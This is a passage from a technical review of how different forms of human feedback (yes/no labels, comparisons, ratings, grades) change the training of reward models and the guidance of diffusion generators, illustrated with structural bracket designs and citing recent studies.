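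The example closest to bracket design is *TO-Agents*, which describes human evaluation as a central bottleneck in computational design. After one comment from the designer, an AI judge takes over and scores each structure from 1 to 5 for how tree-like it looks. In each of two design tasks, 6 of 10 trials produced at least one design that matched the designer's preference. That result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how often a person would agree with the judge's individual scores.

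Models come closer to human judgement on a narrower yes/no question. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two doctoral students with experience of computer-aided design judged whether each pair of rendered parts showed the same design. AI models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. But the answers the students agreed on matched a strict geometric check only 76.1 percent of the time, so a model that reproduces human judgements also reproduces human oversights.

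## How does the form of feedback change the training of the reward model?

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the collected judgements. Each form of feedback needs a different loss, which determines what a score means and how much one mistaken judgement can change that score.

### Four losses on three brackets

The network gives each design a single numerical score, z. Most of the losses below turn scores into probabilities with the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

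For yes/no labels, S(z) is the predicted chance of a "yes". The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log S(z) after a "yes" and −log(1 − S(z)) after a "no". Its gradient with respect to the score is

gradient = S(z) − y,

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Training moves the score in the opposite direction. If the network gives bracket A a 50 percent chance and the engineer accepts it, the gradient is −0.5 and the score rises. If the predicted chance is already 88 percent, the gradient is only −0.12.

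For comparisons, the loss is −log S(z_winner − z_loser). If the network gave the winner a probability p of winning, then

gradient for winner = −(1 − p), gradient for loser = 1 − p.

The winner's score rises by as much as the loser's falls, so a comparison changes the gap between two scores but not their average.

For ratings, the loss is half the squared error, ½(z − y)², where the score z is a predicted rating and y is the actual rating. The gradient with respect to z is z − y.

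An engineer might also sort designs into ordered grades, such as "unusable", "usable" and "good". A cumulative-link loss places thresholds along the range of scores, with one grade between each threshold and the next. If the thresholds are 0 and 1.5, the chance of "unusable" is S(0 − z), the chance of "good" is S(z − 1.5), and "usable" has the remaining probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the engineer gave, and its gradient works out as

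gradient = P(higher grade) − P(lower grade).

With a single threshold at 0, this becomes the yes/no loss. The same idea works for strength of preference. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a person places more blank cards between two options to show a stronger preference. If the person has no cards to place, the formula reduces to the formula for an ordinary comparison.

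Suppose an untrained network gives brackets A, B and C each a score of 0. An engineer accepts A and B and rejects C, prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, rates the brackets 70, 60 and 30, and grades them good, usable and unusable. The program converts the ratings to the utility scale by subtracting 50 and dividing by 10. The table shows the change in each score implied by the gradients.

| Feedback | A | B | C | Meaning of the trained score |
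|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | S(z) is the chance of a "yes" |
| Comparisons | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | Utility, without a zero point |
| Ratings | +2.00 | +1.00 | −2.00 | Predicted rating |
| Grades | +0.82 | +0.32 | −0.50 | Position relative to the thresholds |

The labels move A and B equally, because the engineer accepted both. In the comparisons, B wins once and loses once, so its score doesn't change. The ratings and grades raise both sound brackets, but A by more. (The sizes in different rows aren't comparable, since the engineer can choose how large a step to take.)

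### How far the scores move

With ratings, training stops changing a design's score once it matches the rating. With comparisons and yes/no labels, training can keep pushing scores further apart. If A beats B in their only comparison, the loss is 0.31 when A's score is 1 higher than B's and 0.007 when it is 5 higher, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. When there are few judgements and none contradict each other, the size of the gap depends mostly on when the engineer stops training, or on a penalty for large weights.

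In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared reward models for language trained with different forms of feedback. The model trained on ratings typically gave scores within the 0 to 4 range of its training data, while their best model trained with comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

Squared error has the opposite weakness, because a large mistake in a rating causes a large change in the score. If a tired engineer types 7 instead of 70 for bracket A, and the network had correctly predicted 70, training would lower its score by 6.3 units. A single mistaken label or comparison can't change a score by more than 1 at the same step size. In a set of 50 ratings, one typing error could do noticeable damage unless the engineer limits the size of each change.

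Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of including the strength of a preference, m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If g is the gap between the winner's and the loser's scores, the three losses are

plain: −log S(g),
margin: −log S(g − m),
scaled: −m · log S(g).

Suppose the judge says that A is much better than C, and the network already scores A 4 points above C, which is the right gap. All three losses would still widen the gap. The plain loss would change each score by 0.02, the scaled loss by 0.05 and the margin loss by 0.27. Scaling the loss has the same effect as showing the network the pair m times, whereas the margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above m.

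A cumulative-link loss can learn the thresholds from the data, but each threshold is another number to estimate, and seven levels of preference need six. Afsharrad and colleagues tried learning all six separately and also tried a symmetric version with three, in which "A is much better" and "B is much better" share a threshold. The symmetric version makes more sense for a small set of labels. Ignoring the strength of preferences may work even better, since *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that plain comparisons can recover a ranking better than graded ones.

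### Choosing pairs

Kim and colleagues' labelling screen already shows a grid of designs for one load case, so an engineer could switch from labels to comparisons without much new software. The reward model would need to take the load case as an input, as their model for support violations does, because a thick arm may be sensible under a heavy load and wasteful under a light one. If both designs in every pair share a load case, though, the scores may not be comparable between load cases.

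Some evidence supports comparing designs from different load cases. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton had a program judge pairs of chatbot answers. Reward models learned more from pairs that answered different prompts than from pairs that answered the same prompt. The benefit was large when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of ten answers.

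In their model, a judge makes fewer mistakes when the two answers differ more in utility, and doubling the spread of utilities raises the share of correct judgments from 67 to 78 percent. A program can compare answers to different prompts as easily as answers to the same one, but an engineer comparing a lightly loaded bracket with a heavily loaded one has to allow for the loads. Choosing dissimilar brackets for the same load case would probably provide some of the benefit without this difficulty.

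Yes/no labels can also supply pairs. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) labelled 250,000 generated videos as pass or fail, then trained a Bradley–Terry model on pairs in which a passing video is preferred to a failing one, even if the two came from different prompts. An engineer with 70 accepted and 30 rejected brackets could make 2,100 such pairs, but they would contain no more information than the original 100 labels.

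Lian and colleagues chose yes/no labels over comparisons because their annotators agreed more often on labels. When five people judged the same videos both ways, agreement was 77 percent for labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.49) and 55 percent for comparisons (kappa 0.35). People may therefore be more consistent when they check one item for a specific fault than when they choose the better of two, even if comparing is more consistent than rating.

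### Ties and failed designs

The plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't account for ties. One solution is to count a tie as half a win for each design, which moves their scores closer together. Lian and colleagues did this for pairs of passing videos to keep the reward model from giving a few of them extreme scores because of an irrelevant feature. They left out pairs of failing videos because one could be much worse than the other. For brackets, this method would suit a reward model that only checks validity, but a model that also has to rank sound designs would learn to ignore the difference between A and B.

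When people report the ties themselves, a better solution is to treat a tie as a third outcome. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which

P(A wins) = S(g − log θ), P(B wins) = S(−g − log θ),

where g is A's score minus B's, and a tie has the remaining probability. This is a cumulative-link loss on the gap, with thresholds at plus and minus log θ. They set θ to 5, which means that two equal designs tie 67 percent of the time and brackets A and B tie 58 percent of the time. An engineer whose colleagues declare a tie for only a third of equal pairs should set θ to 2. Liu and colleagues found that a plain Bradley–Terry model gave sizeable score gaps to many tied pairs, while the version with ties kept those gaps near zero. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss and the same value of 5.

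A judge comparing two failed brackets needs a way to reject both. If the judge must choose between two brackets like C that both start with a score of 0, the plain loss raises the winner's score by 0.5 even though that bracket is useless. With Rho and Lee's "neither" answer, the three choices start with a probability of one third each. Answering "neither" lowers both scores by 0.33. Choosing A over B raises A's score by 0.67 and lowers B's by 0.33.

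### Strict and generous judges

A reward model trained on several people's ratings needs an extra number for each person, b_j, which measures how generously judge j rates. The loss becomes ½(z + b_j − y)², and training adjusts b_j along with the network. If the strict engineer gives A and B 70 and 60 and the generous one gives them 95 and 85, the fitted values of b_j are −12.5 and +12.5. Subtracting these from each engineer's ratings gives 82.5 for A and 72.5 for B in both cases.

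The judges' generosity terms b_j should add up to zero, since otherwise the program could raise all of them and lower every score by the same amount without changing the loss. It also helps to penalise large values, so that a judge who gives only three ratings doesn't get an extreme correction. Yes/no labels need a similar term, because a strict judge has a higher pass mark. Comparisons don't need one, because b_j applies to both designs and cancels out.

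### Training on noised designs

A reward model can learn to score half-finished designs by training on noisy copies of designs that people have judged, as in Yoon and colleagues' work on handwritten digits. But the noise hides the differences that led people to choose one design over another.

Suppose brackets A and B differ in 20 cells, which are solid in A and empty in B. After noising, the difference in each cell shrinks to √ᾱ_t, while the noise has a standard deviation of √(1−ᾱ_t). An ideal observer who knows both original designs and which cells to check would correctly say which noisy image is which 97 percent of the time when √ᾱ_t is 0.5, 62 percent when it is 0.1, and 51 percent at the end of Ho and colleagues' schedule. A network that has to learn which cells matter from a few dozen pairs will do worse.

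Noise obscures defects too, but yes/no labels have an advantage in training. Yoon and colleagues defined the reward for a noisy image as the probability that a person would accept the original, given only the noisy version. Training with cross-entropy estimates this probability directly, and when the noise hides everything, the best estimate is the overall acceptance rate. In a comparison, the probability that A beats B is an average over all the designs that the two noisy images could have come from. The Bradley–Terry formula generally can't reproduce this average exactly from separate scores for the two images, so it is only an approximation. Each comparison also involves two noisy images instead of one, and the differences within a batch of sound designs may be slight even before noise is added.

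Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, addressed this problem in an image reward model called DiNa-LRM. They added the same noise to both images in a pair, so the images still differed only where the originals did. They also made the model less certain as the noise increased. Their formula replaces S with the cumulative bell curve Φ:

P(winner preferred) = Φ((z_winner − z_loser) / √(2(2t² + 0.01))),

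where t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. A lead of 0.2 means a 92 percent chance of winning between clean images but only 58 percent at t = 0.5. This keeps very noisy pairs from causing large, mostly random changes in the network.

The model was trained on about 800,000 comparisons and tested on how often it gave the higher score to the image that people preferred. The table compares its average over four test sets with its result on the one that came from the same collection as the training data.

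| Noise during training | Four test sets | Same collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 74.4% |
| One high level, t = 0.7 | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| All levels | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| All levels, less certainty when noisy | 71.5% | 75.0% |

Noise made little difference on familiar images but helped considerably on unfamiliar ones. Part of that gain may come from the test, since the model scored images with moderate noise (t = 0.4) by default. Accuracy was highest for t between about 0.3 and 0.7, and lower for clean and very noisy images.

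A reward model can still learn something from heavily noised pairs. At t = 0.8, the method in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) predicts preferences better than the other noise-aware models tested on three of four benchmarks. These models follow *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) in reusing parts of a large image generator, which has already learned to interpret noisy images. Kim and colleagues instead trained a small network from scratch and found its predictions of floating material unreliable at high noise. A preference for slightly thicker members would probably be at least as hard to detect. Yoon and colleagues' other method, which scores an estimate of the finished design, would let an engineer train on clean pairs, but early estimates may also lack the relevant details.

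### Ratings against comparisons

As in the study of Chinese paintings, Wang and colleagues had the same people both rate and compare the same items. Usually three to five annotators per task rated two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. When the two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

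Wang and colleagues then trained some versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on the ratings and others on 6,766 comparisons. They tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
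| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with weights extrapolated | 94.1 |

Ratings scored about the same as the best use of comparisons alone, as the 0.3-point difference is within the uncertainty of a test this size. Using both gave the highest score, but part of the improvement came from extrapolation, which moves the weights further in the direction the second stage of training had already moved them. The comparison data also had an advantage in quality, because Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference.

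Later results differ. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the test on the same data with many starting models and found that ratings worked much better than comparisons. Liu and colleagues' video study found that comparisons worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model at every amount of training data tested. Professional annotators gave each video a score from 1 to 5 and compared pairs on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparisons capture differences too small to change a five-point score.

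Differences between the tests may explain some of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same annotation project, which favours a model trained to predict those answers. RewardBench takes its pairs from other sources. Image researchers mostly use comparisons anyway, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes pairwise preferences as the typical training data. For three-dimensional objects, *3DGen-Bench* (2025) offers both a reward model based on human preferences and a separate predictor of absolute scores.

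In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison with simulated judges. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or a car merge into traffic. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description, in which the simulated judge evaluated groups of similar situations. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples, and a robot or car then learned to maximize the reward model's score.

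Metz and colleagues found that no form of feedback was best in every task. Other forms matched or beat comparisons in many tasks, and descriptions generally did best. In the robot tasks, reward models trained on accurate ratings or comparisons correlated well with the true reward, but both got noticeably worse as errors were added. A high correlation didn't guarantee that the robot behaved well, which is a reason to test a reward model on the designs it produces as well as on held-out judgements.

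This experiment can't show whether people should give ratings or comparisons, because Metz and colleagues derived both from the same true reward and added similar amounts of noise. The main argument for comparisons is that people make them more consistently, and the simulation left out that difference. It also excluded nearly equal pairs, which would have been the hardest to judge.

### A simple classifier for comparisons

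Sun, Shen and Ton questioned whether comparisons need the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained an ordinary classifier on individual answers, with winners labeled "yes" and losers labeled "no", ignoring which answers were compared with each other. The classifier estimates how often an answer would beat a randomly chosen one.

If every pair of brackets A, B and C is equally common, those rates are 86, 61 and 3 percent. Converting them back to scores with the yes/no formula gives 1.8, 0.5 and −3.4. The order is right, but the gaps of 1.3 and 3.8 are larger than the true gaps of 1 and 3. Only the order matters for picking the best of many candidates.

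In more than 12,000 training runs with language models, the classifier usually chose better answers than the Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated judge was moderately noisy, it did better at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model did better only when fewer than 10 percent of the judge's answers were wrong. Human error rates in the crowdsourced tasks were mostly above 10 percent.

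This result supports using a different loss for comparisons, but it doesn't support asking people for yes/no labels. The classifier also depends on which designs are paired. If an engineer compares excellent brackets with each other for one load case and broken ones with each other for another, half of each group is labeled "yes" and half "no". With a few dozen pairs, the network could easily learn to score some broken brackets above some excellent ones. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this mistake because it only compares scores within a pair.

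### Training with fewer than 100 judgements

Although the formulas apply to any amount of data, the experimental rankings of the losses may not hold for small training sets. The smallest training sets described above contained thousands of judgements, and most of the networks had already learned from huge amounts of text or images. With fewer than 100 labels, as Kim and colleagues often had, chance differences between training sets could easily change the results by more than the 1 or 2 points that separate one loss from another.

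Reusing a trained network should help with any form of feedback. Liu and colleagues' DiNa-LRM lost only 1.2 points of accuracy when they kept the image generator fixed and trained just the layers that turn its features into a score. An engineer could do the same with TopoDiff's denoising network, although even DiNa-LRM's final layers were trained on 800,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues got more training examples from their labels by flipping and slightly altering the designs. For comparisons, the program has to flip both designs together with their loads and supports.

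Yoon and colleagues used a weighted cross-entropy loss, which can give rare bad examples more influence in training. If 10 of 100 brackets are bad, counting each bad one nine times balances the two groups. But the model's output then no longer matches the actual chance that people accept a bracket. A bracket that people accept 73 percent of the time would get a predicted chance of 23 percent, and one they accept half the time would get 10 percent. The order of the brackets wouldn't change.

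Combining forms of feedback may be more useful than choosing one. If yes/no labels and comparisons reflect the same utility, one network can learn from both by adding the two losses. Suppose all scores start at 0, and an engineer accepts brackets A and B, rejects C and prefers A to B. In total, A's score changes by +1, B's by 0 and C's by −0.5. The labels set the pass mark, and the comparison separates A from B. Ratings must first be converted to the same scale. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to combine ratings with comparisons, because it shows that reducing the squared error of the scores also lowers an upper limit on how often they put a pair in the wrong order.

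The engineer also has to hold back some judgements to test the reward model, and the right measure depends on the form of feedback:

- For yes/no labels, count the missed defects and the false alarms separately. If 10 percent of brackets are defective, a model that accepts everything is right 90 percent of the time.
- For comparisons, measure the share of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50 percent, and check that tied pairs have small gaps.
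- For ratings, use the squared error, along with a measure of ranking such as Kendall's tau.
- For grades, count both exact matches and answers within one grade.

All comparisons from one load case should go into either the training set or the test set, because a network may recognise a bracket it saw in another pair during training. Liu and colleagues' video study held back 13,000 pairs whose prompts never appeared in training. An engineer with 100 comparisons might hold back 20, but if the model gets 16 of those right, its 80 percent accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Repeating the split so that every load case is tested once makes better use of the data, though even 80 correct out of 100 would leave a standard error of at least 4 points.

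## How does the form of feedback change the guidance of the generator?

Guidance changes a half-finished design in the direction that raises the logarithm of a score. Yes/no labels naturally lead to a score that levels off once a design is acceptable, so guidance stops there. Comparisons and ratings lead to a score that keeps rising, so guidance continues however good the design already is. This continued guidance can improve designs that are already sound, but it can also push them beyond the range where the reward model is accurate.

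### A pull that fades and a pull that doesn't

A network trained on yes/no labels gives each design a score z and predicts approval with probability S(z), where S is the Bradley–Terry curve. Guidance uses the gradient of log S(z), which is

(1 − S(z)) · ∇z.

The factor in front is the predicted chance of rejection. It is 0.88 for bracket C, 0.27 for B and 0.12 for A, so the guidance weakens as the design improves.

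A network trained on comparisons gives each design a utility u. To guide with it, the program treats exp(βu) as the score, where β is the guidance strength (and has nothing to do with the noise variances β_t). The logarithm of that score is βu, and its gradient is

β · ∇u.

This factor is the same for all three brackets.

Suppose the variance is 0.01, the strength is 2, and making one cell denser raises either network's score at a rate of 5. The utility rule then raises the cell's density by 0.10 in every bracket, while the yes/no rule raises it by 0.088 in C, 0.027 in B and 0.012 in A.

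The guidance weakens as the reward model's predicted chance of approval rises, even if the design is unsound. If the model wrongly gives a bracket with a detached arm a 98 percent chance of approval, the guidance to reattach the arm has only 2 percent of its full strength.

An engineer can also avoid the fading by guiding with z instead of log S(z). But yes/no labels contain little information about how passing designs differ, so the direction of ∇z may be unreliable for those designs.

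### The designs that result

As in censoring, the yes/no rule guides the generator toward p(x)·S(u), where p(x) is the unguided generator's distribution. The utility rule guides it toward p(x)·exp(βu). The table shows both targets for a generator that initially produces A, B and C equally often.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, p · S(u) | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Utility, p · exp(u) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
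| Utility, p · exp(2u) | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |

The utility rule makes sound bracket A 2.7 times as common as sound bracket B, compared with 1.2 times under the yes/no rule. If the utilities of A and B were 5 and 4 instead of 2 and 1, the ratio would still be 2.7 under the utility rule but only 1.01 under the yes/no rule. The yes/no rule would then need a strength of about 87 to bring the ratio back to 2.7. At that strength, the factor for a bad bracket like C would be 77 instead of 0.88, and such a large push could wreck the design.

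The price of favouring the best designs is variety. At β = 2, nearly nine out of ten brackets are the same one.

### Choosing the strength

A strength of 1 has a clear meaning for yes/no labels because S(z) is a probability, but a utility score has no natural unit. If longer training doubles all the gaps between a comparison model's scores, β = 1 gives the result in the last row of the table instead of the row above. Ratings have the same problem. If the network predicts ratings of 70, 60 and 30 and the engineer sets β to 1, bracket A becomes about 22,000 times as common as B. Setting β to 0.1 restores the shares of 72, 27 and 1 percent.

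Dividing the scores by their standard deviation over a batch of unguided designs would make β comparable between reward models, but the engineer would still have to choose its value. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, knew of no principled method for tuning guidance strength. They describe a theoretical analysis of data that falls into several clusters. When the denoising steps were too large, strong guidance could split a central cluster into two groups that did not exist in the original data.

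### Pulling too far

At strength 1, the yes/no rule limits the damage a mistaken score can do. An approval probability can't exceed 1, so the rule can't multiply a design's probability by more than 1 divided by the average approval rate. For the three brackets, that rate is 0.58 and the limit is 1.7. The utility rule has no such limit. If the reward model wrongly gives a defective bracket a utility of 8, the odds of generating it rather than a bracket with a utility of 0 rise by a factor of about 3,000 at β = 1.

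The errors can be less dramatic. Suppose the arm thicknesses of unguided brackets follow a bell curve, and let x be the thickness in standard deviations above the typical bracket. One reward model has learned a utility of x from comparisons, and another has learned an approval probability of S(x) from yes/no labels. The true quality is x − x²/4, so extra thickness helps only up to x = 2. At guidance strength s, the most common thickness under the utility rule is s. Under the yes/no rule, it is the solution of x = s(1 − S(x)).

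| Strength | Thickness, utility rule | True quality | Thickness, yes/no rule | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 0.77 |

The utility rule finds the best bracket if the engineer happens to choose a strength of 2. At a strength of 4, it has lost the whole gain to over-optimization, although the learned score has kept rising. The yes/no rule doesn't overshoot at any of these strengths, but it stops well short of the best thickness.

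### Aiming for a target rating

An engineer with a reward model trained on ratings can ask for a particular rating instead of the highest possible one. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, did this for images by treating the rating as a bell curve around the network's prediction. With a target a and a spread σ, the gradient is

((a − u)/σ²) · ∇u.

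The pull is now proportional to the distance from the target. With a target of 2 and σ = 1, its strength is 4 for bracket C, 1 for B and 0 for A, and guidance pulls back any bracket that overshoots the target. If the three brackets start out equally likely, A makes up 62 percent of the output, B 38 percent and C almost nothing. This rule removes more of the bad designs than the other two rules do, and it keeps more of B than the utility rule does.

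Guidance still fails if the target reward is too high. Li and colleagues used a fixed, randomly initialised scoring layer as the "true" reward, so they could check every image against it. As they raised the target, the predicted reward kept rising, but the gap between predicted and true reward widened. The images became more colourful and then visibly worse. In a simulated product-design task, the true reward rose almost in line with the target at first and then fell. In a task where a simulated robot hops, the highest possible reward was 400, and setting the target above 320 reduced the reward the robot actually received.

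All of those rewards were computed, so the experiments say nothing about human raters. Li and colleagues also proved a result that bears directly on the choice between comparisons and ratings. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on a small set of judged designs.
2. Use it to score a large set of designs that nobody has judged.
3. Train a diffusion model that takes the score as an input.
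4. Ask that model for designs with a chosen target score.

The shortfall is the target minus the average true reward of the designs produced. They split it into an error from the reward model, an error from the generator, and a penalty for designs that stray from the kind seen in training. Only the reward model's error depends on the form of feedback. With n judgements and d underlying features, its upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

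√(d·log n / n) for ratings, and √((d + log n)/n) for comparisons.

They conclude that learning from comparisons is almost as good as learning from ratings.

That conclusion rests on strong assumptions: true quality is a weighted sum of features, the features follow a bell curve, the pairs are random, and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A weighted sum is a poor description of a bracket's quality, because losing a few cells can make a sound bracket worthless. The formulas also leave out constant multipliers, so one form of feedback might need ten times as many judgements as the other without contradicting the theorem. The choice still depends on how noisy each form is, as in Shah and colleagues' analysis.

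### Half-finished designs

The rules so far describe finished designs, but guidance acts on noisy ones. Let w(x_0) be the weight that a rule gives to a finished design, which is the approval probability for yes/no labels and exp(βu) for utilities. Adding noise to designs drawn from p·w gives each half-finished design x_t a probability proportional to its original probability times the average weight of the finished designs it could have come from. Exact guidance therefore has to use

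∇ log E[w(x_0) | x_t],

where E[… | x_t] means that average.

For yes/no labels, this average is the probability of approval, which a classifier trained on noisy copies already estimates. This is why Yoon and colleagues could show that their guidance approximately produces p·r at strength 1.

A comparison model trained on noisy pairs generally learns something else. Suppose half-finished design X is equally likely to become bracket A or bracket C, while half-finished design Y is certain to become bracket B.

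| Quantity | X | Y | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 0.50 | 0.73 | Y |
| Average of exp(u) | 3.76 | 2.72 | X |
| Chance that its finished design beats the other's | 0.39 | 0.61 | Y |

Exact guidance towards p·exp(u) should favour X, because X may still become the excellent bracket A and later steps can steer it there. But X's finished bracket would lose to Y's 61 percent of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on noisy pairs learns to favour Y and steers the generator in the wrong direction for that target.

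A rating model trained on noisy copies makes the same mistake, since training with squared error makes it predict the average utility, 0 for X and 1 for Y. A simple correction is to convert each rating to exp(βu) before training, so that the network learns the average it needs. Comparisons don't supply a number for each design, but an engineer could first train a comparison model on clean designs, use it to score thousands of the generator's own designs, and train a second network on noisy copies of those. This takes no further human judgements. With a large β, though, a few top designs dominate the average, so the second network needs many examples to estimate it.

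The advantage of yes/no labels also holds only at strength 1. At strength 2, the exact rule uses the average of r², which is about 0.4 for X, whereas squaring the classifier's output gives 0.25. Yoon and colleagues call strengths above 1 a heuristic, and Kim and colleagues also multiplied the log reward by a number greater than 1 to sharpen the gradient.

A simpler workaround, which works with any form of feedback, is to score an estimate of the finished design. Yoon and colleagues did this for their more complex images because a reward model trained on clean images gave poor guidance when applied directly to noisy ones. But they point out that the method has no mathematical guarantee.

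In X, the estimated finished design is the average of brackets A and C, so the cells that join the arm to the bolt are half solid. The reward model must therefore score a blurred bracket unlike any that people have judged. This problem shrinks in the later steps, when only one finished design is still likely.

### Beating a reference design

Comparisons can also produce a fading pull. The engineer chooses a reference design for the load case, and the program guides towards designs that would beat it:

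score = S(u − u_ref), factor on ∇u = 1 − S(u − u_ref).

The probability that a design loses to the reference scales the guidance, so the guidance weakens once the design is clearly better than the reference. The reference also gives the reward a zero point, which comparisons alone don't set.

| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely acceptable bracket (utility 0) | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Bracket B (utility 1) | 57% | 39% | 4% |
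| Bracket A (utility 2) | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Outstanding bracket (utility 5) | 72% | 27% | 1% |

If the reference design is barely acceptable, this rule is the same as the yes/no rule. If the reference is outstanding, the rule is almost the same as the utility rule at β = 1, because every design is far below the reference. An engineer can therefore set where the guidance should start to weaken by choosing a familiar bracket as the reference, which is easier to reason about than a value of β. If the criterion is appearance or ease of manufacture, the solver's design for the load case might be a convenient reference.

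*Preference-Guided Diffusion for Multi-Objective Offline Optimization* (Annadani, Belakaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving reference. Its method, PGD-MOO, handles several objectives at once, such as low weight and high stiffness. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A classifier takes two noisy designs and predicts whether the first dominates the second. If neither design dominates, the training label favours the one whose results lie further from those of its neighbours, which rewards variety.

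The reference starts as the best design in the data. After each denoising step, the program replaces it with the half-finished design from that step, so each step is guided toward improving on the last. The designs being compared stay closely matched, so the guidance never fades permanently. Moving the reference lets the generator go beyond the designs in its training data, but it also removes the protection that a fixed reference gives against over-optimization.

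Annadani and colleagues compared two versions of PGD-MOO with ten other methods and with the best designs in the data. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better. ParetoFlow, another guided generator, uses a separate predictor for each objective. Hypervolume measures how good the designs are across all the objectives, and spread measures how evenly they cover the possible trade-offs.

| Measure | PGD-MOO | ParetoFlow | Best of the other methods |
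|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, artificial test problems | 4.42 | 7.58 | 5.58 |
| Hypervolume, engineering problems | 7.67 | 6.17 | 3.67 |
| Spread, artificial test problems | 2.83 | 10.0 | 5.92 |
| Spread, engineering problems | 4.28 | 9.0 | 4.6 |

PGD-MOO gave the most varied designs on both the artificial and the engineering problems, apart from a second version of it that trained only on the best 30 percent of the data. It also led in quality on the artificial problems, but did worse than most methods on the engineering problems, which include a disc brake and a rocket injector. The engineering problems have three to seven design variables, far fewer than the 4,096 cells of a TopoDiff bracket.

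The labels came from computed objective values for 60,000 designs per problem, so the results don't show how well the method would work with inconsistent human labels. Annadani and colleagues acknowledge that it can't finely control trade-offs. The classifier predicts whether one bracket is better than another on every objective, but not how much extra weight an engineer would accept for more stiffness. People make such trade-offs when they compare brackets overall, so human comparisons might partly fix this if the judges agree on what matters.

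### A preference classifier for images

The closest thing to comparison-based guidance at scale is *PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generation. It leaves the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trains a small classifier on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human comparisons. The classifier gives an image a score q between 0 and 1, and the method aims for p·q at every noise level.

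For each pair, training uses two neighbouring noise levels and makes the score rise more for the winner than for the loser as noise decreases. To generate an image, the program adds γ·σ_t²·∇log q to each step, where σ_t² is the variance. If the score falls during a step, the program adds some noise back and tries again, up to five times.

Wang and colleagues multiply the generator's probability for each next step by q(x_{t−1})/q(x_t). The results add up to 1 only if q(x_t) equals the average of q(x_{t−1}) over the possible next steps. Exact guidance requires this same averaging condition, but the training loss doesn't enforce it. They acknowledge that their sampling rule is also approximate. They set the guidance weight γ to 25,000, but the score has no fixed scale, so it is hard to tell from this number how strong the guidance is.

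Four automatic scorers rated the guided images higher than unguided ones in 58 to 83 percent of cases. Against Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), the guided images won 43 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the scorer and the prompts. Two other fine-tuned versions did better on some measures and worse on others. So a small classifier can roughly match retraining a whole generator. However, no people judged the results, and one of the scorers, PickScore, was built from the same collection of comparisons as the training data, so its high scores can't rule out over-optimization.

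### Fine-tuning instead of guiding

Engineers can also use preferences to fine-tune the generator itself. This usually aims for the same distribution as the utility rule, p·exp(βu), but it builds the guidance into the network, so the engineer can't reduce its strength afterwards. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) tested fine-tuning on points in eight clusters, four good and four bad. A small diffusion model fine-tuned with DPO deviated from the ideal result and, after long training, also lost some of the good clusters.

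Their remedy turns the fine-tuned model into a guide. At each step, the program calculates both models' predictions and moves from the original one towards the fine-tuned one:

prediction = original + w · (fine-tuned − original).

The engineer chooses w when generating. Because w can amplify the model's effect, brief training is enough. On photographs and illustrations, this method gave higher automatic scores, more realistic images and more variety than DPO alone.

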